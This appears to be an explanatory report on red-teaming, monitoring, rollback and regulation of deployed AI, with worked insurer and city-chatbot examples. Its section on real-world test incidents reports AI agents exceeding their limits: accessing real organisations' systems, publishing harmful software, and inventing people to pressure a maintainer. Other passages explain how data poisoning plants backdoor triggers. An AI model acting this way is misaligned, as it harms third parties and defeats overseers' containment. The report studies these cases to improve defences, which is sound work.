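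IMDA found human testing and review so expensive that it is looking for ways to automate them. A program can repeat the fixed set every night, make thousands of new attempts by varying old ones, and find failures that occur only once in several hundred runs. But it tries only the kinds of attack its designers thought of, and it usually relies on another language model to judge the answers. Participants in a Singapore testing pilot found such judges versatile and easy to scale but also risky, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The participants rarely used off-the-shelf tests except to check for harmful content. Most wrote test questions for their own applications, and many added red-teaming. The city should have a lawyer re-grade a random sample of the automatically graded answers, including some that passed.

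With a standing reward, the city pays anyone who reports a new failure, at any time of year. This brings in reports from people who use the chatbot for their own needs and would otherwise post a screenshot or say nothing. If the city paid for every successful attempt, it might pay for the same discovery 63 times, so it should pay only for the first report of each distinct fault. People will look for the faults that earn them money, so it should pay more for those that could cost someone their home. It also has to promise not to take legal action against people who follow the program's rules. Staff need time to read the reports, and if they are as strict as Singapore's reviewers, they will reject two in five. The city can't use the reports to calculate how often attempts succeed, because nobody reports the ones that failed.

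| Approach | Main cost to the city | Good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | 75 hours for 300 attempts at 15 minutes each | Advice that sounds right but misstates the law | Few attempts, and testers may share assumptions |
| Public exercise | Prizes, a separate copy of the system and many reports to judge | Unexpected failures in many languages | Uneven effort |
| Automated tests | Computing time and checks on the judge | Old faults that return, and rare ones | Limited to the kinds of attack its designers included |
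| Rewards | Payments and staff time all year | Failures in real use | No record of failed attempts |

The best combination for a single city is probably a nightly run of the fixed set, a quarterly expert round and a small reward for reports. A large public exercise makes more sense for the vendor, which can spread the cost over all its customers. The city can then ask to see the results for the model it rents.

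### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing an agent that can use a computer is riskier than testing a chatbot that only writes answers, because the agent may do real harm if the test environment is connected to the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

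Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The models were told to break into fictional companies and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment had left the connection open. In one case, a model obtained several hundred rows of data from a real company's database. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers.

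The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to show that newer models behave better.

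AISI had its own incident in the same month and disclosed it in August. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

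AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, and none had escaped from its test environment. AISI had also switched off the model developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs without that mistake. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary.

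Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs overall. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Nine out of 43, or 21%, therefore does not reliably show how often the model misbehaves in tests.

AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Martin points out in *Control, ownership, perspective* that nobody was fully monitoring the agents in real time during any of the three organisations' incidents. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time and check that each task has a permitted solution.

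Anthropic thinks its models might have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Such instructions take little effort and are worth including, but it is safer to follow AISI's view that containment should not depend on the model's restraint. Some tests are less realistic without internet access, but testers can often use simulated websites and tools instead, as both Gray Swan competitions did.

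If the city later lets its chatbot look up tenants' records and send letters, it should red-team a separate copy with invented tenants and a mail server that delivers nothing. Before each round, an engineer tries to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and cancels the round if the attempt succeeds. Environments supplied by contractors get the same check, because Anthropic's open connection was in its partner's environment. During the round, someone with the authority to stop the test watches the log. Afterwards, the engineer deletes the copy and starts the next round from a clean one, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next result.

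## Updating, rolling back and retiring a model

Once investigators have confirmed a fault, someone has to choose a remedy. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does much of the detection of problems in deployed models, but people still do much of the investigating and responding. Guan and colleagues compare applying the same correction to every fault with treating a patient without a diagnosis. The table shows which evidence favours which remedy.

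| Remedy | Evidence that favours it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data source | Every record from one feed changed at the same moment. | Decisions already made on the bad data |
| Change the threshold | The model still ranks claims well, but its scores are all too high or too low. | Kinds of fraud that the model has never learned |
| Update the retrieved documents | The chatbot answers correctly when a tester gives it the right text. | Mistakes it makes even with the right text |
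| Retrain | The right answers have changed or new kinds of case have appeared, and there are enough reliable labels. | False labels and poison in the new data |
| Roll back | The fault began with the latest release, and the earlier version does well on today's inputs. | Anything that has changed in the world since the earlier version |
| Withdraw | No other remedy is ready, and the mistakes do more harm than having no model. | The work the model used to do |

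Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy for the insurer. Suppose label drift raises fraud from 2% to 4% of claims. The odds that any given claim is fraudulent rise by a factor of

(0.04/0.96) / (0.02/0.98) ≈ 2.04.

A claim with a 50% chance of being fraudulent now gets a score of 0.33. The insurer can therefore lower its threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 without changing the model.

Whether to withdraw a model depends on what would replace it. The insurer's investigators check 300 flagged claims a month and find 180 frauds. If they picked 300 claims at random, they would find about six frauds, so even a badly weakened classifier is worth keeping for a while. The city should withdraw its chatbot much sooner, because a wrong answer about an eviction can lead to a tenant losing their home, and tenants can phone the housing office instead. The city can also switch off only the affected subject,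 such as terminations, until someone corrects the reference store.

### Replacing a model step by step

The insurer starts by freezing the data. It records the signed root of the training file, the version of the training program and all its settings, so that a colleague can repeat the run. Then it trains the new model.

Next, the insurer runs the old and new models on the same sealed test claims and compares the results claim by claim. Suppose the old model catches 150 of the 200 frauds and the new one catches 156. The new model catches 16 frauds that the old one missed, but misses 10 that the old one caught. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Someone should also read the 10 new misses. If eight of them came through the same garage, the insurer should check for poisoned data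 before going further.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that manufacturers compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one. The comparison with the original guards against slow decline. If the insurer accepted any model whose fraud detection rate was no more than one percentage point below the previous model's, the rate could fall from 75% to 63% in a year without a failed test. The insurer should run the original model on the current test claims, because the model's old score came from different claims.

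The new model then runs alongside the old one in what engineers call a shadow deployment. It scores every live claim, but the insurer acts only on the old model's scores. If the old model flags 300 claims in a month and the new one flags 310, with 250 in common, investigators need another 120 hours to check the 60 that only the new model flags. The FDA is considering similar trials as evidence for devices that use generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. A shadow deployment can't show how people would react to the new model. If the city tests a new chatbot this way, tenants still see the old chatbot's answers and base their follow-up questions on them.

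After that, the insurer releases the new model for a small share of policies, say 5%, and keeps each policy on the same version throughout. This limits the damage from a bad release, but 5% is too little to measure fraud detection. The new model would process 600 claims a month, including about 12 frauds. It would catch nine at a detection rate of 75% and six at 50%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The small release can still reveal cruder faults, such as flagging too many claims. The model should flag about 15 of the 600, and it would flag 30 or more by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000.

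Throughout the release, the insurer keeps the old version ready to run, along with its threshold, software libraries and data format. It writes down the conditions for a rollback in advance and names someone who can order one without calling a meeting. It should also rehearse switching back, because the old model may no longer read the current data feed.

A rollback doesn't undo decisions the faulty version has already made. The insurer has to run the old model on every claim the faulty version processed and reopen the doubtful ones. The FDA similarly asks device manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and make the new results available.

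### How retraining can do harm

Retraining can build poisoned data into the model, so the insurer keeps claims affected by unexplained changes out of the training data. Retraining can also go wrong when no claimant, honest or fraudulent, is trying to poison the data, because the model's decisions help determine the labels it is later trained on.

Suppose 100 claims a month report battery faults, and 60 of them are fraudulent. The classifier scores 50 of the 100 claims above 0.5, and investigators check those 50 and find 30 frauds. Nobody checks the other 50, so the insurer records them as honest, although 30 are frauds. The training labels now show 30 frauds in 100 battery claims instead of 60. If the next model learns only from that month and can't tell one battery claim from another, it gives each new one a score of 0.3 and flags none, so that month's records contain no battery fraud. With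 a year of claims in the training data, this feedback loop would take longer to hide the fraud.

The random sample that investigators already check can break the loop. They review 200 of the 11,700 unflagged claims each month, so each reviewed claim can count as 58.5 claims in training. The insurer then leaves out the claims that nobody checked. The drawback is that one fraud found in the sample counts as much as 58 flagged ones, so the insurer should combine several months of samples.

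The city could create a similar loop if housing officers let the chatbot draft their replies and the city later fine-tunes it on those replies. The chatbot would then be trained on any mistake that an officer overlooked. The city should record which replies began as chatbot drafts and exclude them from the training data unless a second officer has checked them against the law.

Retraining can also make a model lose knowledge it still needs, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues point out that this makes the model worse at future cases that resemble old ones, and that a medical model may forget rare conditions or particular groups of patients. The insurer's model could forget how to recognise staged collisions after a year in which fraudsters preferred battery faults, and the ring could go back to staging them.

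Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise large changes to the parameters, or freeze the parts of the model that matter most for old cases. Mixing in old examples is simplest, but the insurer has to check their labels against current law first to avoid teaching the model repealed rules. The insurer should also keep a separate set of older fraud cases for testing. A new model that catches more fraud overall but far fewer staged collisions should not replace the old one.

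### Finding the last sound version after poisoning

Suppose that in July investigators catch the fraud ring that writes "courtesy wash included" in its claims. The insurer stops retraining and searches its log for the ring's earliest claim, which arrived on 14 March. It then adds the phrase to the 150 fraudulent test claims that each monthly model normally catches.

| Model | Newest claims in its training data | Ring's claims in its training data | Frauds that pass as honest with the phrase |
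|---|---|---|---|
| March | February | 0 | 1 of 150 |
| April | March | 3 | 2 of 150 |
| May | April | 11 | 9 of 150 |
| June | May | 26 | 71 of 150 |
| July | June | 40 | 132 of 150 |

The March model is the last sound version as far as anyone knows. April's does almost as well in the test, but it was trained on three of the ring's claims, which may contain a second, undiscovered trigger. Before the insurer relies on the March model, investigators should look for earlier claims through garages with the same owners. That model is also four months old, so the insurer should use it only while training a clean replacement.

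The insurer then lists everything that depends on the April to July models. If each month's training starts from the previous month's parameters, the backdoor can survive after the ring's claims have dropped out of the training data. A second classifier trained on the main one's scores is also suspect. The "honest" labels on claims that the poisoned models let through are suspect too, because the insurer never investigated those claims. If it removes only the ring's original 40 claims, the next model can learn the backdoor from those later claims.

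A language model's vendor has to trace its fine-tuned and compressed copies, and any model that learned from its output. Reading that output is not enough to show that the models trained on it are safe, since Draganov and colleagues showed that a planted trait can pass through seemingly unrelated text. The provenance log therefore has to record which models each one was copied from or learned from, as well as its data.

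Deleting the bad examples from the database changes only future training, because a trained model contains parameters instead of the examples themselves. At each training step, the program typically computes

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient,

where the gradient depends on the current examples and on the old parameters. If a poisoned claim alters the parameters at step 500, the program calculates every later step from that altered position. Reversing step 500 alone would leave the claim's influence on all the steps that followed.

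Some simpler models do allow exact removal. A spam filter that only counts words can subtract a deleted message's words from its counts. The insurer would also save work if it had trained 101 classifiers on separate groups of claims and let them vote. To remove 29 poisoned claims, it would have to retrain at most 29 of them.

### Removing a behaviour without full retraining

Machine unlearning methods are designed to remove something a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. The evidence so far suggests that they can weaken a behaviour but often don't remove it.

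The simplest approach is to continue training on clean data. This weakened the planted preference for one company in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Backdoors were more persistent in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger.

A defender who knows the trigger can supply the missing examples. The insurer could add "courtesy wash included" to some known frauds, keep their fraud labels and continue training. It should also add the phrase to the same share of honest claims, because otherwise the model might learn to flag every customer whose garage offers a free wash. It should then test the model on similar phrases, such as "free wash included". This approach does not help against a trigger that nobody has found.

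Developers can also try to alter the part of the model that produces the behaviour. That part is hard to find, because features that reveal a trigger, like those in *LLM Forensics*, don't necessarily control the backdoor. Training a model to forget also has limits, as Liu and colleagues found with outdated functions.

The insurer gains little from unlearning because it retrains its model every month anyway. A vendor has more reason to try it, since retraining a large language model can take months. Even full retraining works only if the developer has found the poisoned examples, so the insurer and the vendor both need to repeat their backdoor tests afterwards.

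### What the FDA approves in advance

A US law of December 2022 lets a medical device manufacturer get approval for certain future changes when it gets approval for the device itself. To do this, it submits a predetermined change control plan. FDA recommends that the plan have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will apply to every device or only at certain sites.
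- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still asks for the same three parts. Only the underlying law is binding, not the guidance.

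One hypothetical device in the 2024 edition is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. FDA gives no figures, but suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most two percentage points.

The manufacturer collects new data, keeps the test patients separate from the training patients and retrains the model. False alarms fall significantly, and the new model detects 89.5% of emergencies. If the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate is −1.4 to +0.4 points, the model passes because even the lower end is within the limit. With fewer test patients, the same estimate might have an interval of −2.9 to +1.9 points, and the model would fail.

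If the model passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the updated model without a new application. If the model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

FDA's other examples show where advance approval ends.

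| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Software for skin lesions | Two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different way of determining the right answer |
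| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs in the same images |

In the ventilator example, which is the strictest, the manufacturer makes a change that FDA has approved but loses the benefit of the approval because it could not follow the agreed method. FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally put a device in breach of federal law, which can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application.

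This procedure's main strength is that the manufacturer must set the required results before it sees the new model's performance. But FDA doesn't intend to review again whether each change made under the plan was adequate, so much depends on the manufacturer's own tests and records. The manufacturer also decides the conditions for a rollback. Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans, since an international regulators' forum has issued guidance on them for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

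The insurer could write such a plan for itself. The head of modelling could release each month's retrained model if it uses the same fields and method and passes the agreed tests. A committee would have to approve a new data supplier, a new definition of fraud or use of the classifier on home insurance.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

The city can't write a complete plan of this kind, because its vendor decides when the model changes. Device manufacturers have the same problem. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which is not official policy. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains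 that suppliers often reveal little about the underlying model, which makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or the device.

The city should rent a fixed version of the model, identified by its own name or date, instead of one with a label such as "latest", which the vendor can switch to a new model at any time. Even then, the vendor may change its safety filters, its search tool or the instructions it adds to each question, so the city still needs to run its weekly test questions. With a fixed version, the city also doesn't get the vendor's improvements until it switches.

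A new model that the vendor claims is better overall may still be worse for tenants. Guan and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions over time, and they warn that updates meant to improve some abilities can weaken others. The city's chatbot has to follow instructions, such as asking for a missing date, so the city should test how well it follows them separately from how well it knows the law.

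Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the contract needs a notice period long enough to test and release a replacement. The city might need one week for its sealed questions and past failures, two for a new red-team round and a lawyer's review, three for corrections, two for a shadow run and two for a staged release. That is ten weeks in total, so 60 days' notice would be too short. Four months would leave time to repeat a failed step or find another vendor.

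Once the vendor shuts down the old version, the city can no longer roll back to it or run it on new questions. Before then, the city should save the old model's answers to every test question and prepare another fallback, such as a tested model from a second vendor or a page that only searches the official texts.

Because the insurer controls its own classifier, it can keep a retired version for as long as customers can dispute old decisions. It stores the model with its hash, training record, threshold and test results, and removes the model's access to live claims. It also has to check whether any other program still reads the old scores. For example, a payment program that treats a missing score as zero would approve every claim.

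## What laws and official guidance require, and what evidence shows compliance

The records that help the insurer answer a customer who disputes an old decision also let an auditor check how well the insurer tested and monitored its models. The auditor first has to establish which rules bind the insurer. Laws and binding orders impose duties on particular organisations, and an authority can act against those that don't comply. Technical standards are voluntary, although some laws presume that an organisation complies if it follows the right standard. The ten practices that NSA and its partners recommend for securing data are advice, which binds nobody, but an auditor can still use them to judge whether a company's methods are sound.

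### Which systems the EU AI Act covers, and when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its technical duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A system is generally high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as pricing life and health insurance or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

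The two invented systems are probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't include detecting fraud in motor claims or answering tenants' general questions. That would change if the insurer built a model to price health insurance, or if the city let its chatbot decide who gets housing benefit. An auditor should ask for the provider's reasoning in writing. If a use appears in Annex III but the provider believes its system poses no significant risk, the provider must document that assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

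*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The EU's stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Duties | Original start | Start since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
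| The most capable general models (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. Because the dates have moved once, an auditor should check the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, before relying on those dates.

A high-risk system already in use on the starting date is generally exempt from the duties until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the insurer released a health-pricing model in November 2027, the auditor would need proof of the release date and a record of the model's design on that date. It is less clear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change. For systems that keep learning, the Act lets providers describe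 planned changes in their first assessment, much as the FDA approves some changes to medical devices in advance.

### What the Act requires of providers

**Article 10** covers training, validation and test data. The provider's data management must cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what assumptions they made and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A signed data log is good evidence of compliance, but the Act doesn't require hashes or signatures. The Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation, so a test set that has leaked into the training data hardly qualifies. If a system involves no training, the data rules apply only to its test data.

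Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It gives no figures, so an auditor can't fail a fraud model just because it catches 75% of frauds. However, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the auditor can check that statement by rerunning the test.

The article requires the provider to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Systems that keep learning also need protection against feedback loops, such as the insurer recording unchecked claims as honest and then training on them.

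The July amendment repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The rule doesn't apply to accuracy or robustness. An auditor should check whether the declaration covers poisoning and evasion, because ordinary security measures such as passwords and software updates wouldn't stop them.

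**Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start on the later dates, so in practice the monitoring duty starts then too.

The monitoring plan belongs in the system's technical documentation. The original Act provided for a binding template, which the EU dropped so that providers could adapt their monitoring to their own organisations. The European Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start. This flexibility will make it harder for an auditor to compare one provider's monitoring with another's.

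Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the article on fines began to apply a year later (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). A provider can follow an approved code of practice to help show compliance, but doing so doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

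The city's vendor may have to do such testing, but the Act directs that testing at large-scale risks. The vendor could meet Article 55 without asking its model any questions about tenancy law, so the city still needs its own tests.

If the city built a high-risk system on the vendor's model, it would be the provider of that system and couldn't pass the provider's duties on. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier promises the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added a fine for breaking this rule. An auditor should check that the agreement covers notice of model changes, access for testing and known limitations, since a contract that promises only "reasonable assistance" gives the city little evidence of compliance.

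### Annual audits in Illinois

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, makes Illinois the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California and New York, which have similar laws, do not require independent audits.

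A company covered by Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for staying compliant, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of the models the Act covers and no financial conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer who distrusts an audit can't sue under it.

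The auditor has to decide whether the company is in "substantial compliance". If a developer promised to red-team each of its eight releases in a year and missed one, the answer could depend on which release it missed, and two auditors might reasonably disagree. The overall verdict could hide a serious gap, so it helps to look in the published report for how many promises the auditor checked and how many the company broke.

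The city can use these reports when it chooses a vendor, but they won't show that its chatbot gives correct answers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what each developer's safety framework has to address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models, but the list doesn't cover the accuracy of ordinary answers.

### Rules for US federal agencies

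The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs how US federal agencies carry out the president's policies. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 binds most agencies but not cities or private companies. The strictest part applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety, housing or insurance.

Before using such a system, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment summarises the data, sets dates for reassessment and includes comments from a reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the system. The official who accepts the risk has to sign it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for changes in its software, data or use. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency has to stop it safely.

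An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The first method provides better evidence because in the second, the vendor reports its own results.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Limited pilot projects are exempt. An auditor should therefore ask for the lists of waivers and pilots along with the completed assessments, and check how long each pilot has lasted.

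The same memorandum also encourages, but does not require, agencies to document where a vendor's training data came from and to check that the vendor hasn't trained on known test data. Its list of risks includes evasion but not poisoning.

A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers contracts for large language models. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to adopt rules requiring vendors to follow the administration's principles on truthful and politically neutral output. They also had to give staff a way to report answers that break those principles. Such reports could reveal outdated answers, but only if staff recognise them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

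### The monitoring problems that NIST collected

Organisations can comply with laws that require monitoring only if they know how to do it. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners what obstacles they face. The report describes problems but sets no requirements that an organisation could meet or breach.

The researchers held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by subject, which produced six categories of monitoring.

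| Category | What it checks | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to the weekly test questions |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Whether people understand it and get good output | Tenants who don't realise that it can be wrong |
| Security | Whether it resists attacks and misuse | False documents in the reference store |
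| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Enquiries kept longer than privacy law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people overall | Fewer tenants seeking legal help they need |

The first gap is in methods, where participants said they lacked trusted guidelines and often didn't know what to measure or what to do after an alarm. Certificates may not help much. Rao and colleagues cite research that found international standards and the EU AI Act differ on what counts as an AI system, so auditors should compare a certificate's scope with the legal duty.

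Correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are hard to use because different parts of a system store them in different places. They may also contain personal data that a company can't share without consent.

Information sharing is the fourth problem. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and the customers can't inspect the model's internals. Public incident databases each apply their own criteria, and participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour. If the city's vendor refuses to share its logs, the auditor should record the request and the refusal as a gap in the evidence rather than assume the vendor found nothing.

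These findings show that the problems exist, but not how common they are, because the participants were not a random sample and their comments are anonymous. Relatively few of the comments and papers dealt with compliance monitoring. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

### Records that show a duty was met

A policy shows only what an organisation intended to do, so an auditor needs a record of what somebody did, when, to which version of the model, and with what result. The table lists suggested records. The rules prescribe the exact form of only two of them, the signed impact assessment and the published audit report.

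| Duty | Good evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | A signed log of sources and changes, and the error rate in a random sample of labels | A data policy, or a supplier's promise that it knows of no bad data |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | A dated test report that identifies the model and the test set by their hashes | One accuracy figure with no date or version |
| Poisoning (Article 15) | The share of deliberately planted backdoors that staff found | A receipt for scanning software |
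| Evasion (Article 15) | Results of an adaptive attack, with the permitted changes and the tester's knowledge | A score against a fixed list of old attacks |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | A drift alarm with its cause, the decision taken and the result | A monitoring plan, or a picture of a dashboard |
| Adversarial testing (Article 55) | A red-team log that includes failed attempts, and a repeat test after each fix | An announcement that experts tested the model |
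| High-impact federal AI (M-25-21) | A signed assessment with the reviewer's objections and the agency's replies | An empty assessment form |
| Annual audit (SB 315) | A report that describes the auditor's own tests and the failures found | A summary that says only "substantially compliant" |

The auditor should repeat some of the work instead of only reading about it. For the insurer, the auditor could recompute the root hash of one month's claims file and compare it with the signed record. The auditor could also change one amount in a copy of the file and see whether the training program stops. If it doesn't, the written procedure is weak evidence of compliance.

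Records written just before an audit are another problem. The insurer's append-only log helps expose them because someone outside the modelling team already holds a copy of the latest hash. If staff had added March's missing test report in November, it would appear among November's entries, whatever date they typed on it.

A log with no alarms needs an explanation too. With the insurer's stricter setting for drift tests, chance alone produces a false alarm about once every 100 days. The probability of a whole year without one is

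0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6%.

A year without alarms more likely means somebody switched off the monitoring or raised the threshold. The auditor can find out by rerunning the tests on an old month's claims.

For large logs, a random sample is enough. Suppose the insurer recorded 60 alarms, complaints and failed hash checks in a year. If the auditor picks 20 at random and finds a recorded cause and decision for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most six of the 60 lack a recorded cause or decision. The sample can't reveal problems that nobody logged, so the auditor should also take a few events known from outside sources, such as a change in the law, and check that they appear in the log.

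### Whether duties produce checks or paperwork

Supporters of fixed duties can argue that organisations neglect monitoring because it costs money now, while the harm it guards against may never occur or may fall on somebody else. Participants in the NIST workshops similarly complained that customers don't want to pay extra for monitoring, companies have little reason to report incidents, and competition rewards speed. A legal duty imposes the cost on competitors as well, so a careful company no longer loses out by testing.

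Outside audits also address a doubt about self-reporting. One participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Illinois requires developers to hire an independent auditor. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract renewed, so the rule on financial conflicts is very important.

The opposing argument is that organisations produce whatever the auditor asks to see. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. If an auditor counts completed assessments, staff will complete them, perhaps by copying last year's. Paperwork can also delay useful checks. One participant described waiting months for permission to study how people use a system, even though the study was exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research.

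Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The deadline seems to have led to some work. The reclassifications are harder to interpret, because an agency may have corrected an honest mistake or avoided the requirements. An auditor can tell which happened only by reading the agency's written reasons and checking whether the system still influences the same decisions.

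Agencies' compliance plans are weaker evidence. FedScoop reports that the Department of Labor described a new impact assessment form, and that the Department of Homeland Security had created the risk framework it promised a year earlier. These examples show that officials set up procedures, but not that anyone used them to find a fault.

Agencies can also easily ignore a reporting duty that isn't promptly enforced. The Small Business Administration had to publish a list of its AI uses every year but published none for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first list appeared in March 2026. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the failure, but only after the lists had been missing for years.

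None of this evidence compares how often systems fail with and without such duties, so it can't settle the argument. It does favour requiring results over requiring plans, because a dated test or a repeated attack, unlike a plan, can expose a fault. A regulator could collect better evidence by having auditors plant the same faults, such as a changed label, a backdoor and a repealed rule, in copies of many organisations' systems. If organisations under a legal duty found no more of these faults than the others, the duty would mainly be producing paperwork.
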